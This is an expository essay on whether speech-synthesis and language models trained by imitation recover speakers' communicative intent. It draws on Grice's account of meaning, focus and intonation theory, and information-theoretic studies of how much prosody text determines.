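# Does training on surface behaviour recover the communicative intent behind it?

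## The question and the ideas it rests on

An English speaker can say "The manager booked the flight" to correct two different mistakes. If a colleague has just said that the assistant booked the flight, the speaker stresses "manager". If the colleague thinks that the manager booked a hotel, the speaker stresses "flight". If the speaker stresses the wrong word, the listener looks for a mistake that nobody made. Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026) use this sentence in *Knowing What to Stress*, which tests whether computer voices change the emphasis to suit the conversation.

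Text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into speech, learn from recordings of people talking. Suppose a system learned only from these recordings. To say both versions of the booking sentence correctly, it would have to learn how an emphasised word sounds, and the recordings contain many examples. It would also have to learn when speakers move the emphasis, which here depends on what somebody else has just got wrong. The recordings have no notes explaining that the emphasis corrects who did the booking. The system might still infer this from enough conversations that include both the mistake and the correction, or it might learn a simpler pattern that produces the same sound most of the time.

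*Surface behaviour* is what a recording shows, such as words, sounds or actions, without the reasons for them. The relevant part in the booking sentence is *prosody*, which is the pitch, timing, loudness and phrasing of speech, as distinct from its words. An *accent* here means emphasis that makes one word stand out, not a regional way of pronouncing words.

Speech researchers differ on whether to define prosody by its communicative purpose. *Synthesising prosody with insufficient context* (Hodari, 2022) defines it partly by what speakers use it to convey, such as meaning, emphasis, emotion, humour and sarcasm. *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron* (Skerry-Ryan, Battenberg and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the variation that remains after accounting for the speech sounds, the speaker's identity and the recording conditions. The second definition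 suits engineers because it requires no labelling, but it also includes variation that has no communicative purpose, such as the effects of running short of breath.

The reason behind an accent is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that helps to cause what we observe. An infection behind a patient's temperature readings is another. Engineers also use "latent" for the compact numerical code that a system like Skerry-Ryan and colleagues' computes from a recording to reproduce its prosody. That code summarises how somebody said a sentence, which need not correspond to why they said it that way.

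### Communicative intent

Discussions of what speakers mean often start from the philosopher Paul Grice's paper *Meaning* (1957), which begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "to mean". Someone who says that a patient's spots mean measles can't sensibly add that the patient doesn't have measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Somebody also means something by the rings, which isn't true of the spots.

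To explain the difference, Grice then proposes that a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to have an effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Wanting to produce a belief is not enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to believe something, but does not mean anything by the handkerchief. Nor is it enough to want the audience to notice the intention. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead and no doubt wanted her to see that he wanted it, but the head would have convinced her whether or not she recognised his intention.

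The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with a driver who flashes her headlights at a car waiting at a junction at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, and to recognise that she intends this. She also intends that recognition to be part of his reason for believing it, since a flash from her headlights is no evidence about his. An accent on "manager" works in much the same way. Extra pitch and loudness are no evidence about flights, and they help only because the listener takes them as the speaker's way of pointing at the mistake.

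The 1957 definition needed repairs. If Rachel asks for an acquaintance's name and Roger answers "Rose", hearing the name may be enough to remind her, so she doesn't need to recognise Roger's intention, though he plainly meant something. Grice revised the account in 1968 partly to handle cases like this. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer added cases where a speaker lets the hearer see one intention and hides another, and concluded that the intentions that make up an act of meaning must all be out in the open. A looser definition avoids most of this dispute and is enough for the booking sentence. A speaker's *communicative intent* is what the speaker wants a listener to understand and to recognise as meant.

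A communicative intent succeeds only if the audience recognises it. An ordinary goal doesn't need this recognition. Somebody walking to a door can reach it whether or not anyone is watching. Grice gives the example of a policeman who can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. A driver would brake for the man in the road as he would for a fallen tree, but the wave works only if the driver understands it. Likewise, a spoken correction fails if the listener does not take it as a correction, however well the speaker pronounced it.

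Speakers usually have an ordinary goal beyond their communicative intent. The speaker may stress "manager" so that people will stop blaming the assistant for an expensive ticket. Grice leaves this further goal out of what the speaker means, because once listeners accept that it was the manager, whether they stop blaming the assistant depends on that fact alone. A learner could recover the communicative intent and miss the further goal, or the reverse.

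Prosody also carries both what speakers mean and what they reveal unintentionally. In Grice's example, a spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, as spots are of measles, while a deliberate frown can tell somebody that one is displeased. Similarly, a speaker's voice may go flat because they are bored, or they may flatten it to tell someone to stop talking, and the two may sound alike. A system that learns from the sound gets both kinds with nothing to tell them apart.

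Grice thought that people judge communicative and ordinary intentions by much the same evidence. We assume that a man calling for a pump at a fire wants one that can help put it out, not a bicycle pump, just as we assume that a man running from a bull is trying to escape it. In both cases, we look for an obvious purpose that fits what the person said or did. This similarity makes it reasonable to try methods built for ordinary goals on speech too. One such method is inverse planning, which infers a person's goal by asking which goal would make their observed actions sensible.

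### Imitation learning

*Imitation learning* is training a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call the demonstrator an "expert", who may be a person or another program. The learner is trained to approximate the expert's policy, which is the rule, written down or not, that maps situations to the expert's actions. They say the usual aim is to replicate the expert's behaviour rather than to discover better strategies.

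The simplest version is *behavioural cloning*. One collects many examples of a situation paired with what the expert did in it, then trains the system to predict the action from the situation, much as one might train it to predict a dog's breed from a photograph. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads. The training data include the crossroads and the expert's right turn, but not the reason for the turn, which might be that the expert was heading for the hospital, avoiding roadworks or lost.

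According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this assumes that the expert acts optimally and that one can infer the correct action for a situation directly from the demonstrations. The booking sentence shows that the second assumption depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation is only the written sentence, there are two correct ways to read it aloud, and the demonstrations will appear to contradict each other.

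*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to estimate a reward function, which scores how well each action serves the demonstrator's goal. The system then looks for behaviour that scores well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as the two primary approaches to imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as learning "how" an expert solves a task versus asking "why" the expert behaves that way.

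Text-to-speech closely fits the description of cloning. The SII-OpenMOSS Team's *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent design. One program converts audio into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of codes for short stretches of sound, and a second learns to predict the tokens in order. The situation is the written text plus the speech so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people talking in millions of hours of podcasts, audiobooks, broadcasts, films and other recordings, all of whom presumably had reasons for talking as they did.

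Language-model pretraining applies the same method to text. The situation is everything written so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes the same point, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends it to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model further on example answers.

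Some systems combine the speech case and the text case. *TTSonic* (2026) starts from the weights of Qwen3.5, a text language model, adds speech tokens to its vocabulary and continues training it to predict the next token. Whatever the text model has learned about conversations is therefore at least present when the system starts learning to speak.

### Three senses of "recover"

People who ask whether a system has recovered an intent may mean different things, and the answer can be yes for one meaning and no for the others.

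*Matching* means producing output that fits the intent, such as putting the accent on "manager" to correct who did the booking. *Representing* means having an internal state that encodes the intent, so that someone inspecting the system could tell which correction it is making. *Pursuing* means acting to fulfil the intent in new situations. If the listener replied, "So the assistant has the tickets?", a system that pursued the correction would try again in other words, and if it had to write instead of speak, it might use italics.

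A system can match the right surface behaviour without encoding the intent behind it. For example, a voice that always accents the last noun will correctly stress "flight" whenever somebody is wrong about what the manager booked, even though it represents nothing about anybody's mistakes. Turetzky and colleagues test sentences in pairs because a fixed habit can get one side of a pair right by chance, but never both. Even getting both sides right does not show that the system encodes the intent. A voice that accents whichever word nobody has said yet would get both versions of the booking sentence right. It would fail on "Did the manager or the assistant book the flight?", where every word of the answer has already been said and the accent still belongs on "manager".

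A system can also represent something internally without fully using it in its answers. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied audio-language models, which take in speech and answer in text. They played the models recordings that had the same or nearly the same wording but differed in how the speaker sounded, such as a question and a statement, and asked the models to name the category. They could repeatedly read the right category from a model's internal states, but its answers only partly used it. They consider the evidence weaker for questions and statements than for emotions. A category like "question" is only part of a communicative intent, but it is a part a listener needs.

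Saying that a model "represents" a property is a modest claim in this kind of work. Researchers often test it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the property from the model's internal states. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, warn that a successful probe does not imply that the model has a concept of prominence or can use it when generating output.

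Representing a goal is also different from pursuing it. A detective who works out which bank a gang means to rob represents the gang's goal without sharing it. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of healthcare professionals speaking Cantonese as they would to older adults, which includes speaking slowly. One version of the system, trained to maximise a learned score for resembling those recordings, stretched out its speech and filled it with pauses, and older listeners did not much like it. Presumably the professionals slow down so that people can follow them, and a system pursuing that goal would have stopped slowing down once it no longer helped. A version trained by supervised prediction alone kept close to the professionals' pace, so the problem came from maximising the score rather than from cloning. Being easy to follow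 is an ordinary goal, since a speaker can achieve it without the patient recognising it.

### What the context reveals and what only the speaker knows

A system can fairly be expected to recover an intent only if it has some information that bears on that intent. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues use the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". If it answers "Where did the cat sit?", the speaker may accent "mat", and anyone who heard the question can see why. The speaker may also raise their pitch to convey doubt about whether the cat was really there, but nothing in the question indicates that doubt. The context therefore *reveals* the intent behind the accent, while the doubt stays *private* until the speaker's voice conveys it.

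Grice says that when an utterance could mean either of two things, people turn to the context and ask which meaning would be relevant to whatever else the speaker is saying or doing. Sometimes they have to ask the speaker afterwards. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recall the linguist Dwight Bolinger's pessimistic remark that accent, or emphasis, is predictable only if you are a mind-reader. They also find that two people reading the same audiobook text aloud often emphasise different words. Some of that difference must come from habit rather than intent.

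Whether an intent is private or revealed by context depends on the system's input. If a TTS system receives only the booking sentence, the correction is private, even if everyone in the room would find it obvious, but adding the colleague's remark reveals it. Hodari argues that a system will always lack some of the relevant context, because prosody also depends on the speakers' relationship, their moods and how each of them sees the conversation, and nobody can collect all of that. Hodari's response is to build systems that can say a sentence in several ways, and then to sample among those ways, let a person choose, or use further context as it becomes available.

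During training, a system has the speaker's audio, in which an accent on "manager" is a clue that somebody was wrong about the manager, but it has no such audio when it produces its own speech. Private intents can therefore leave traces throughout the training data and still be unavailable to the system when it speaks.

This changes how one should count errors. When a voice misplaces an accent that the context called for, it has failed to learn or use information that was available to it. Missing a speaker's private intent is a wrong guess, and more training on the same material would not have revealed that intent. Grice noticed a case in which there may be no settled intent to recover. A philosopher asked what an unclear passage in one of their own books meant may be deciding how to take the words more than remembering what they meant.

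## What prosody tells a listener about the speaker's intent

A listener who hears "The MANAGER booked the flight" (capitals mark the accent) learns who booked it and also what the speaker thinks the conversation is about. Linguists study this as *information structure*, or how a sentence divides into what is given, new and contrasted in its context. English speakers express much of it through prosody, so information structure is a natural place to look for intent in a recording.

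An expression is *given* if somebody has already mentioned what it stands for, or if the context supplies it. In an example from Kratzer and Selkirk's *Deconstructing Information Structure*, one person asks whether anybody ate some missing clementines, and another answers, "PAULA might have eaten the clementines." Everything from "eaten" onwards repeats the question, so the speaker says it without much prominence.

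*Focus* is the part of a sentence that the speaker sets against alternatives. If someone says that Sarah mailed the caramels, the reply "No, ELIZA mailed the caramels" sets Eliza against Sarah. If someone asks who mailed the caramels, the reply might be "PAULA mailed the caramels". The two replies look alike in capitals, with a prominent name and then a flat stretch, but Kratzer and Selkirk analyse them differently. Eliza is contrasted with someone else, while Paula, on the most natural reading, is merely new. They argue that English grammar doesn't mark newness, and that "Paula" stands out because the rest of the sentence is given and the accent has to go somewhere. Some people use "focus" more broadly. Rooth, in *Notions of Focus Anaphoricity*, traces the modern term to Michael Halliday, who in 1967 applied it to the part of an answer that fills in the question.

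A *contrastive topic* picks out one of several matters the speaker could address and leaves the others open. Suppose somebody asks, "What about the beans? Who ate them?" The answer "FRED ate the BEANS", with pitch falling and then rising on "beans", suggests that other people may have eaten the other food. Kratzer and Selkirk favour Noah Constant's analysis, in which a contrastive topic is an ordinary focus in a special position in the sentence.

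The *question under discussion* is the question that an utterance answers, even if nobody asked it aloud. "The MANAGER booked the flight" answers the question of who booked it. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, describes conversation as a game whose moves are questions and the assertions that answer them. Once the players accept a question, they stick to it until they answer it or see that they can't. They may also break it into smaller questions, as when "What do you like?" leads to "What food do you like?"

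### How a question selects an accent

Mats Rooth's *alternative semantics*, a theory from 1985 that Rooth developed further in 1992, turns "set against alternatives" into a calculation. It gives every sentence two values. The ordinary value is the proposition that the sentence expresses. The focus value is the set of propositions that one gets by replacing the focused part with anything of the same semantic type. If F marks the focused part, the two versions of the booking sentence come out like this:

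- [The manager]F booked the flight: {*x* booked the flight, for any *x*}
- The manager booked [the flight]F: {the manager booked *y*, for any *y*}

Both have the same ordinary value, that the manager booked the flight. The focus values share that proposition and almost nothing else.

Roberts treats a question, too, as a set of propositions, namely its possible answers. In an office of three people, "Who booked the flight?" stands for the set {the manager booked the flight, the assistant booked the flight, the intern booked the flight}. Rooth requires the context to supply a set of alternatives contained in the sentence's focus value. All three answers belong to the focus value of "The MANAGER booked the flight", so the accent on "manager" suits the question. Only one of them belongs to the focus value of "The manager booked the FLIGHT", which is why that sentence sounds wrong as a reply,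 although it is true and contains the answer.

Corrections work in the same way. A colleague's claim that the assistant booked the flight belongs only to the first set, and a claim that the manager booked a hotel belongs only to the second.

The calculation also helps the listener, who often hears an answer without hearing a question. Roberts argues that prosodic focus in English presupposes a type of question, so a listener can use the accent and other clues to work out which question the speaker is addressing. If somebody walks into a room and says "The MANAGER booked the flight", the others will usually behave as if they had already been discussing who booked it. David Lewis called this kind of adjustment *accommodation*.

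A listener who does this has recovered only part of a communicative intent, because an answer to "Who booked the flight?" and a correction of "The assistant booked the flight" have the same focus value. The listener can get the alternatives from the accent, but needs other evidence to tell whether anybody believed one of them. Roberts calls a speaker's further aims in the world, such as clearing the assistant's name, *domain goals*. These tend to determine which questions people take up, but they are not part of the focus value.

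The accent can also leave it unclear which question the speaker is answering, because it usually falls on "flight" whether the focus is that word alone, "booked the flight" or the whole sentence.

| Question under discussion | Focused part | Alternatives | Accented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who booked the flight? | the manager | *x* booked the flight | manager |
| What did the manager book? | the flight | the manager booked *y* | flight |
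| What did the manager do? | booked the flight | the manager did *P* | flight |
| What happened? | the whole sentence | any proposition | flight |

Someone who knows the question can therefore work out the accent by rule. Inferring the question from the accent is harder, because an accent on "manager" fits only one question but an accent on "flight" fits three. A text-to-speech system can apply the rule if it has the question, but when it learns from recordings whose context is missing, it has to infer the question from the accent.

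### Whether syntax or purpose places the accent

The table rests on the assumption that the speaker's purpose determines the accent. In the early 1970s, most linguists working on the problem thought otherwise. Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle had proposed a Nuclear Stress Rule, which in its simplest form puts the main stress of a normally spoken sentence on the rightmost word that can bear it. A program could apply this rule to a parsed sentence without any information about the conversation.

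Joan Bresnan's 1971 article, *Sentence Stress and Syntactic Transformations*, tried to repair the rule for pairs such as these:

- Helen left DIRECTIONS for George to follow.
- Helen left directions for George to FOLLOW.

In the first sentence, George should follow the directions. In the second, the directions are that he should follow. Bresnan explained the difference by applying the stress rule to the smaller clause first, before the grammar removes any words from it. In the first sentence, that clause begins as something like "George to follow directions". The rule stresses "directions" and weakens "George" and "follow". The grammar then deletes the inner "directions", so the stress moves to the one that remains. In the second sentence, "follow" has no object, so it gets the stress in the smaller clause and keeps it.

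Ladd (1980), in *The Structure of Intonational Meaning*, recounts that several critics produced counterexamples to Bresnan's rule, but nearly all of them still assumed that syntax places the accent. Dwight Bolinger rejected that assumption in *Accent Is Predictable (If You're a Mind-Reader)* (1972), citing phrases like "too many topics to ELUCIDATE". Bresnan's rule should stress "topics", because it is the object of "elucidate", just as "directions" is the object of "follow". Bolinger argued that speakers accent the words that carry the information, or that they want to contrast or charge with emotion. *Three reasons for accenting a definite subject* quotes Bolinger's conclusion that accent "is a matter of information, not of structure". Words that a listener could have predicted tend to be unaccented.

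If Bolinger was right, parsing alone can't determine where accents fall. Researchers have since tried to measure how often it fails in practice by predicting prominence from text.

Susan Schmerling accepted Bolinger's argument against syntax but attacked his explanation that accents go to the unpredictable word. Schmerling's evidence was two announcements of a death. Harry Truman had spent weeks in hospital in a critical condition, with daily bulletins, and when he died Schmerling's mother announced, "Truman DIED." A few weeks later Lyndon Johnson died unexpectedly, and Schmerling's husband said, "JOHNSON died." If Bolinger were right, the accents would be the other way round, because people were expecting Truman's death but not Johnson's.

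These two remembered remarks are weak evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with any account that equates accent with surprise. The question under discussion explains them better. Everybody was already wondering how Truman was, and "died" answered that. Nobody was wondering about Johnson, so the whole sentence was news. Ladd observes that the neutral place for the accent in short sentences of this sort is the noun, as in "My PARENTS called".

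Ladd partly agrees with both sides. Accent expresses focus, and focus belongs to meaning, so Bolinger was right that syntax doesn't decide it. But focus can cover a long phrase, so focus alone doesn't determine which word carries the accent. Ladd proposes that the accent goes to the most accentable syllable of the focused phrase. Nouns are more accentable than other content words, and content words are more accentable than words like "of" and "the". A word is less accentable if it is given. The syntactic rules described part of this last step but were treated as an account of the whole process.

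This account allows for accents that have no purpose of their own. If someone asks whether John has read *Slaughterhouse-Five*, a natural answer is "No, John doesn't READ books." Because the question was about a book, "books" loses its accent, and the accent falls on "read" by default. A listener who took every accent as emphasis would look for a contrast the speaker didn't intend, such as between reading books and writing them.

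Which word a speaker stresses also depends on what the speaker and listener have in common. Ladd notes that linguists often say "language ACQUISITION", since among themselves they can take "language" for granted. A linguist's parents, telling their friends what the dissertation is about, would say "LANGUAGE acquisition". A transcript would show the same two words in both conversations, and might not show who was listening.

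By 1985 Bolinger and Carlos Gussenhoven were no longer arguing about syntax. *Two views of accent* (1985), Gussenhoven's reply to Bolinger, fully endorses the view that accents express the speaker's communicative intentions, but the two still disagreed about how directly accents do so. Bolinger held that speakers accent the individual words they find informative, an approach Gussenhoven calls "highlighting". In Gussenhoven's own "focus-to-accent" approach, the speaker first decides which parts of the meaning to focus, and the rules of the language then determine which words are accented.

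On the highlighting view, a learner who finds the accented word has nearly found what the speaker cared about. On the focus-to-accent view, the learner must also work backwards through a set of rules, which can produce the same accent from different focuses. "John doesn't READ books" favours the focus-to-accent view, because "read" is hardly the informative word in that reply. Ladd reports that Bolinger suggested in correspondence that speakers may use an accent both to highlight one word and to play down the others. That would explain the example, but the accent alone would no longer show which of the two the speaker was doing.

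Other languages give a further reason to distinguish the intent from the accent. Kratzer and Selkirk cite Gungbe, a language of Benin that marks focus with a separate word. Speakers put the particle *wɛ̀* after "Sessinou" to say that it was Sessinou who married Asiaba, and after "Asiaba" to say that it was Asiaba whom Sessinou married. Wolof, spoken in Senegal and the Gambia, moves the focused phrase towards the front. Annie Rialland and Stéphane Robert analysed recordings of Wolof and found no prosodic marking of focus. A Wolof transcript therefore preserves the marking of focus that an English transcript usually loses, and the same intent would be much easier for a system trained only on text to recover in Wolof than in English.

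### How a pitch contour relates a sentence to shared beliefs

Speakers choose a melody as well as which word to accent. They can end "Legumes are a good source of VITAMINS" with a fall or a rise, and they can use either melody with the accent on "good" instead.

In *The Meaning of Intonational Contours in the Interpretation of Discourse* (1990), Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg propose that the parts of a contour have stable meanings, and that listeners infer the speaker's attitude from those parts together with the context. Speakers use the contour to show how a sentence relates to *mutual beliefs*, which are what the people in a conversation think they share. Earlier writers had tried to match whole contours to attitudes such as politeness, surprise or doubt, but Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg object that the same contour occurs with too many attitudes.

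The system has only two tones, high and low, which do three kinds of work.

*Pitch accents* fall on the stressed syllables of individual words. With a plain high accent, the speaker presents the word as new information to add to the shared beliefs. A plain low accent makes a word stand out without adding it. This suits questions like "Do PRUNES have FEET?", where the speaker leaves the listener to connect the two. Four other accents combine two tones, and those that go from low to high evoke a scale or set of alternatives. If the high tone falls on the stressed syllable, the speaker commits to one of them, as in the reply "It's even warm for DECEMBER" to a remark that it is warm for January. If the low tone falls there and the pitch rises afterwards, the speaker avoids committing. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg's example is a doubtful "Sort of" in answer to "Did you take out the garbage?"

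The two accents that fall from high to low suggest that the listener already knows the information or could infer it. During an argument about why a baby had woken in the night, somebody's mother-in-law said "She's TEETHING" with one of these accents, explaining the waking with a fact that both people already knew. The same accents can sound patronising when the listener has no way to infer the information.

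*Phrase accents* come at the end of a smaller phrase and show how closely that phrase belongs with the next. A speaker who asks "Do you want apple juice or orange juice?" and keeps the pitch high after "apple juice" is presenting the two juices as the only options. If the pitch drops there, other drinks may be available.

*Boundary tones* come at the end of a larger phrase. A high one signals that the phrase should be interpreted together with something still to come, and a low one doesn't. The tone can therefore change what a word refers to. Suppose a speaker says "My new car manual is almost unreadable", then "It's quite annoying", and then complains about spending two hours working out how to use the jack. If the first sentence ends with a rise, listeners will probably take "it" to mean the manual. If the second sentence ends with the rise instead, they are more likely to take "it" to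 mean the two hours.

Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg call the theory a first approximation, and most of their support comes from single examples, many of them overheard. They had only a few examples of one of the high-to-low accents, and they couldn't explain why a low tone followed by a high one should evoke a scale while the opposite order calls for an inference. Hirschberg and Diane Litman provided more systematic evidence by studying 100 uses of the word "now" in recordings of a radio phone-in programme. Speakers use "now" both for the present time and to move a conversation along, as in "Now, let's turn to pensions". When the word formed part of a longer phrase, the conversational "now" had either a low accent or none. The "now" about time never had a low accent. The theory predicts this because a word that only organises the conversation adds nothing to the shared beliefs.

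This proposal requires more of a system that imitates speech than a list of emotions or speaking styles would. To choose the right contour, the system would need to track what its listener already believes and what it is going to say next.

### What speakers mark when someone measures

In *Acoustic correlates of information structure* (2010), Mara Breen, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether speakers regularly do what linguists' examples show they can do with prosody. In three experiments, speakers said short sentences such as "Damon fried an omelet last night" in answer to different questions, and listeners tried to work out which question each one answered. One question asked what had happened. Others asked about the subject, verb or object, either directly ("Who fried an omelet last night?") or by naming an alternative ("Did Harry fry an omelet last night?"). The focus could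 therefore be on the whole event, or on any of the three parts with or without a named alternative, which gave seven versions of the same words.

In all three experiments, speakers reliably marked the focused word by saying it louder, longer and at a higher pitch. They also distinguished a focused object from a focused event. "Omelet" was louder, longer and higher in pitch when they were answering "What did Damon fry?" than when they were answering "What happened?"

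Speakers reliably marked the difference between correcting someone and answering an open question only when the experiment made them aware that the same words could be ambiguous. They then made the corrected word louder and longer but lower in pitch, which would be unexpected if a correction were simply a stronger accent.

The result for the object reduces the ambiguity in the table above. Speakers accent "flight" in answering three of the questions, but they may accent it more strongly for one than for another. A listener would still have trouble using this difference to interpret a single sentence, since loudness and length also vary with the speaker, the speaker's mood and the room. Breen and colleagues used a statistical correction to remove differences between individuals before comparing the versions.

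The result for corrections matters more for imitation. Most people whose speech ends up in a training set are not thinking about prosodic ambiguity. If they talk like Breen and colleagues' unprompted speakers, their recordings contain plenty of evidence about which word is in focus but much less about whether the speaker was correcting someone. A system could be trained on all of these recordings without finding a reliable difference in how corrections sound.

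### What a perfect hearing leaves open

Even if a listener or a machine transcribed every accent and tone without error, the transcription would miss some of the speaker's intent, because the relationship between intonation contours and intents is many-to-many.

Ladd gives the example of a question linguists often hear, "How many languages do you SPEAK?" Some people who ask this think that linguistics means learning languages. They take "languages" as given, so the accent falls on "speak" by default. Others know that linguists often study languages they can't speak, and they accent "speak" to ask only about the ones the linguist can. The same accent can therefore reflect either a misunderstanding of linguistics or a fairly good grasp of it.

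A listener can be unsure how much of a sentence is in focus, even if a word like "even" makes it plain that something is. Suppose someone rebukes a friend by saying that even a nineteenth-century professor of CLASSICS would not have been so pedantic. The speaker may mean the most pedantic kind of person imaginable. In a conversation about nineteenth-century pedants, the contrast is between professors of classics and other writers of the period, while in one about nineteenth-century professors, it is between classics and other subjects. Ladd notes that the accent stays on "classics" in all three cases.

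Final rises are at least as ambiguous. A rise can turn a sentence into a question, express doubt, as in "Sort of", or show that a list has not finished. It can also add a question to a statement. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg describe the linguist Mark Liberman approaching a receptionist and saying "My name is Mark Liberman" with a high rise. Liberman did not doubt his name. He was asking whether it meant anything to the receptionist, and so whether he was in the right place for his appointment. In their theory, all these rises point ahead to a further utterance by the speaker or the listener, but that shared meaning is much less specific than what Liberman wanted the receptionist to understand.

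The same tune can accompany opposite beliefs. A diner who hears a waiter ask who ordered the veal may reply "I'm having beef", with a low accent that then rises, to help sort out the plates. A vegetarian handed roast beef may say "I'm having beef" with the same sequence of tones, in disbelief. An early study by Gregory Ward and Hirschberg suggested that pitch range and tempo help to separate the uncertain and incredulous uses of this tune. A better description of the sound would therefore help somewhat, but a listener who had seen the diners order would hardly need it.

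Speakers can also express the same intent in different ways. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg find that a speaker who offers apple juice or orange juice as the only options can put either a high or a low accent on "apple" with almost no difference in meaning. And a speaker who wants to correct a listener about who booked the flight can keep the melody unchanged and say "It was the manager who booked it." Imitating one of these choices exactly gets no closer to the intent than making the other.

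In one of their overheard examples, a daughter telephoned to invite her parents to dinner. Her mother told her father that the callers wanted to know if they could come for DINNER, using the accent that commits a speaker to one of several alternatives. The daughter took the accent as a signal to him to say yes. Perhaps her mother meant him to recognise that she wanted him to say yes, or perhaps she was only pleased and it showed in her voice.

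## How much of the prosody the words determine

One can measure a version of Bolinger's claim that predicting accents takes a mind-reader. This involves giving a program the text of a sentence without the recording, then calculating how much uncertainty remains about how the speaker said it. A text-to-speech system that receives only text is in the same position.

### Entropy and mutual information

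*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it. Suppose an office has recorded everybody who ever said "The manager booked the flight", and half of them stressed "manager" and half stressed "flight". If p(a) is the share of speakers who chose accent a, the entropy of the accent A is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here that comes to one *bit*, the same as for a coin toss. If nine speakers in ten had stressed "flight", it would be 0.47 bits, because someone who always guessed "flight" would be wrong only one time in ten.

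*Conditional entropy*, H(A | C), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after one sees a clue C. The remark that the speaker was correcting leaves no uncertainty, while the written sentence, which is the same every time, leaves the whole bit. Most clues fall in between. Suppose half of the recordings come from the assistant, who stresses "manager" nine times in ten, and half come from a travel clerk, who stresses "flight" nine times in ten. Knowing which of them is speaking leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

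*Mutual information* is the difference between the two quantities:

I(A; C) = H(A) − H(A | C)

The speaker's name therefore carries 0.53 bits about the accent, the remark carries one bit, and the written sentence carries none.

These quantities limit every predictor, however large. Suppose a program is given only the speaker's name and assigns each accent a probability. Its penalty each time is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the accent that occurred, so confident mistakes bring large penalties. Its average penalty can't fall below the conditional entropy of 0.47 bits, and it reaches that figure only if its probabilities are exactly right. Its accuracy can't exceed 90%, because its best strategy is to guess each speaker's usual accent. Processing the name can't improve on these limits, because nothing computed from the name can carry more information about the accent than the name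 itself.

Engineers minimise this same average penalty when they train a classifier or a language model. Researchers can therefore estimate a conditional entropy by training the best predictor they can and measuring its average penalty on new examples. No real predictor is perfect, so this estimate of the remaining uncertainty is too high, and the clue seems less informative than it is. When a study finds little information in the text, the text may contain little, or the model may have been too weak to extract it.

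### How much the surrounding words help

Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) applied this method to prosody in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*. They used LibriTTS, a collection of 585 hours of English audiobooks read by volunteers, and trained language models to predict the loudness, duration, pitch and prominence of each word, and the pause after it. The words carried some, but not all, of the information about each feature. For relative prominence, which is how much a word stands out compared with the three before it, the word alone carried about 0.3 bits of information, and the word with all its surrounding text carried about 0.7.

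One can't turn these figures into a percentage of prosody that the text determines, because loudness and pitch vary continuously, and the entropy of a continuous quantity has no natural zero and can be negative. But Wolf and colleagues pointed out that the part of prosody the words don't determine could set a theoretical limit on text-to-speech.

In *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025) gave the models between zero and nine words on each side of a target word and looked for the point at which more words stopped helping to predict its prosody. On average, earlier words added information up to about five to eight words back, while later words stopped adding any after one or two. Earlier words helped predict pitch, loudness and prominence, but they added no information about duration beyond what the target word itself provided.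 Regev and colleagues suggest that prosody may help listeners whose memory of the earlier words has begun to fade.

The nine-word window is the important figure for communicative intent, because speakers usually correct a mistake in somebody else's turn, or at least in an earlier sentence, and nine words of context will seldom include it. The models also had trouble with longer windows. Some of their estimates of mutual information fell as the context grew, which true mutual information can't do.

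### What the sound adds

Neither study measured what the leftover prosody conveyed. It could have signalled irony or merely reflected a narrator's cold. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* by choosing a property of an utterance, such as whether it is sarcastic, and estimating how much information the text and the audio each carry about it. If the audio contains all the words, subtracting the text's figure from the audio's gives the information that the sound adds.

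The researchers studied sarcasm, emotion and whether a sentence is a question. For sarcasm, they used 690 utterances from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. For emotion, they used podcast recordings that people had sorted into ten categories. For questions, they used the question marks in podcast transcripts as labels, then deleted the punctuation from the text given to the models. Their text models were versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and their main audio model was Whisper, a speech recogniser. They trained both further on each task.

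The audio added 0.20 bits of information to the text for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions. Half of the comedy utterances were sarcastic, so the uncertainty about sarcasm was one bit. The audio models removed about 0.22 bits of it, and the text models about 0.02. A transcript of one line of dialogue was therefore nearly useless for detecting sarcasm, and hearing the line still left most of the uncertainty in place. The text was much more useful for questions, where the audio carried only about 2.4 times as much information as the text. English word order marks many questions, such as "Are you coming?", but not ones like "You're leaving already?"

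Of the three, sarcasm is the best test of communicative intent. A sarcastic speaker normally wants the listener to notice, whereas people often reveal an emotion without meaning to.

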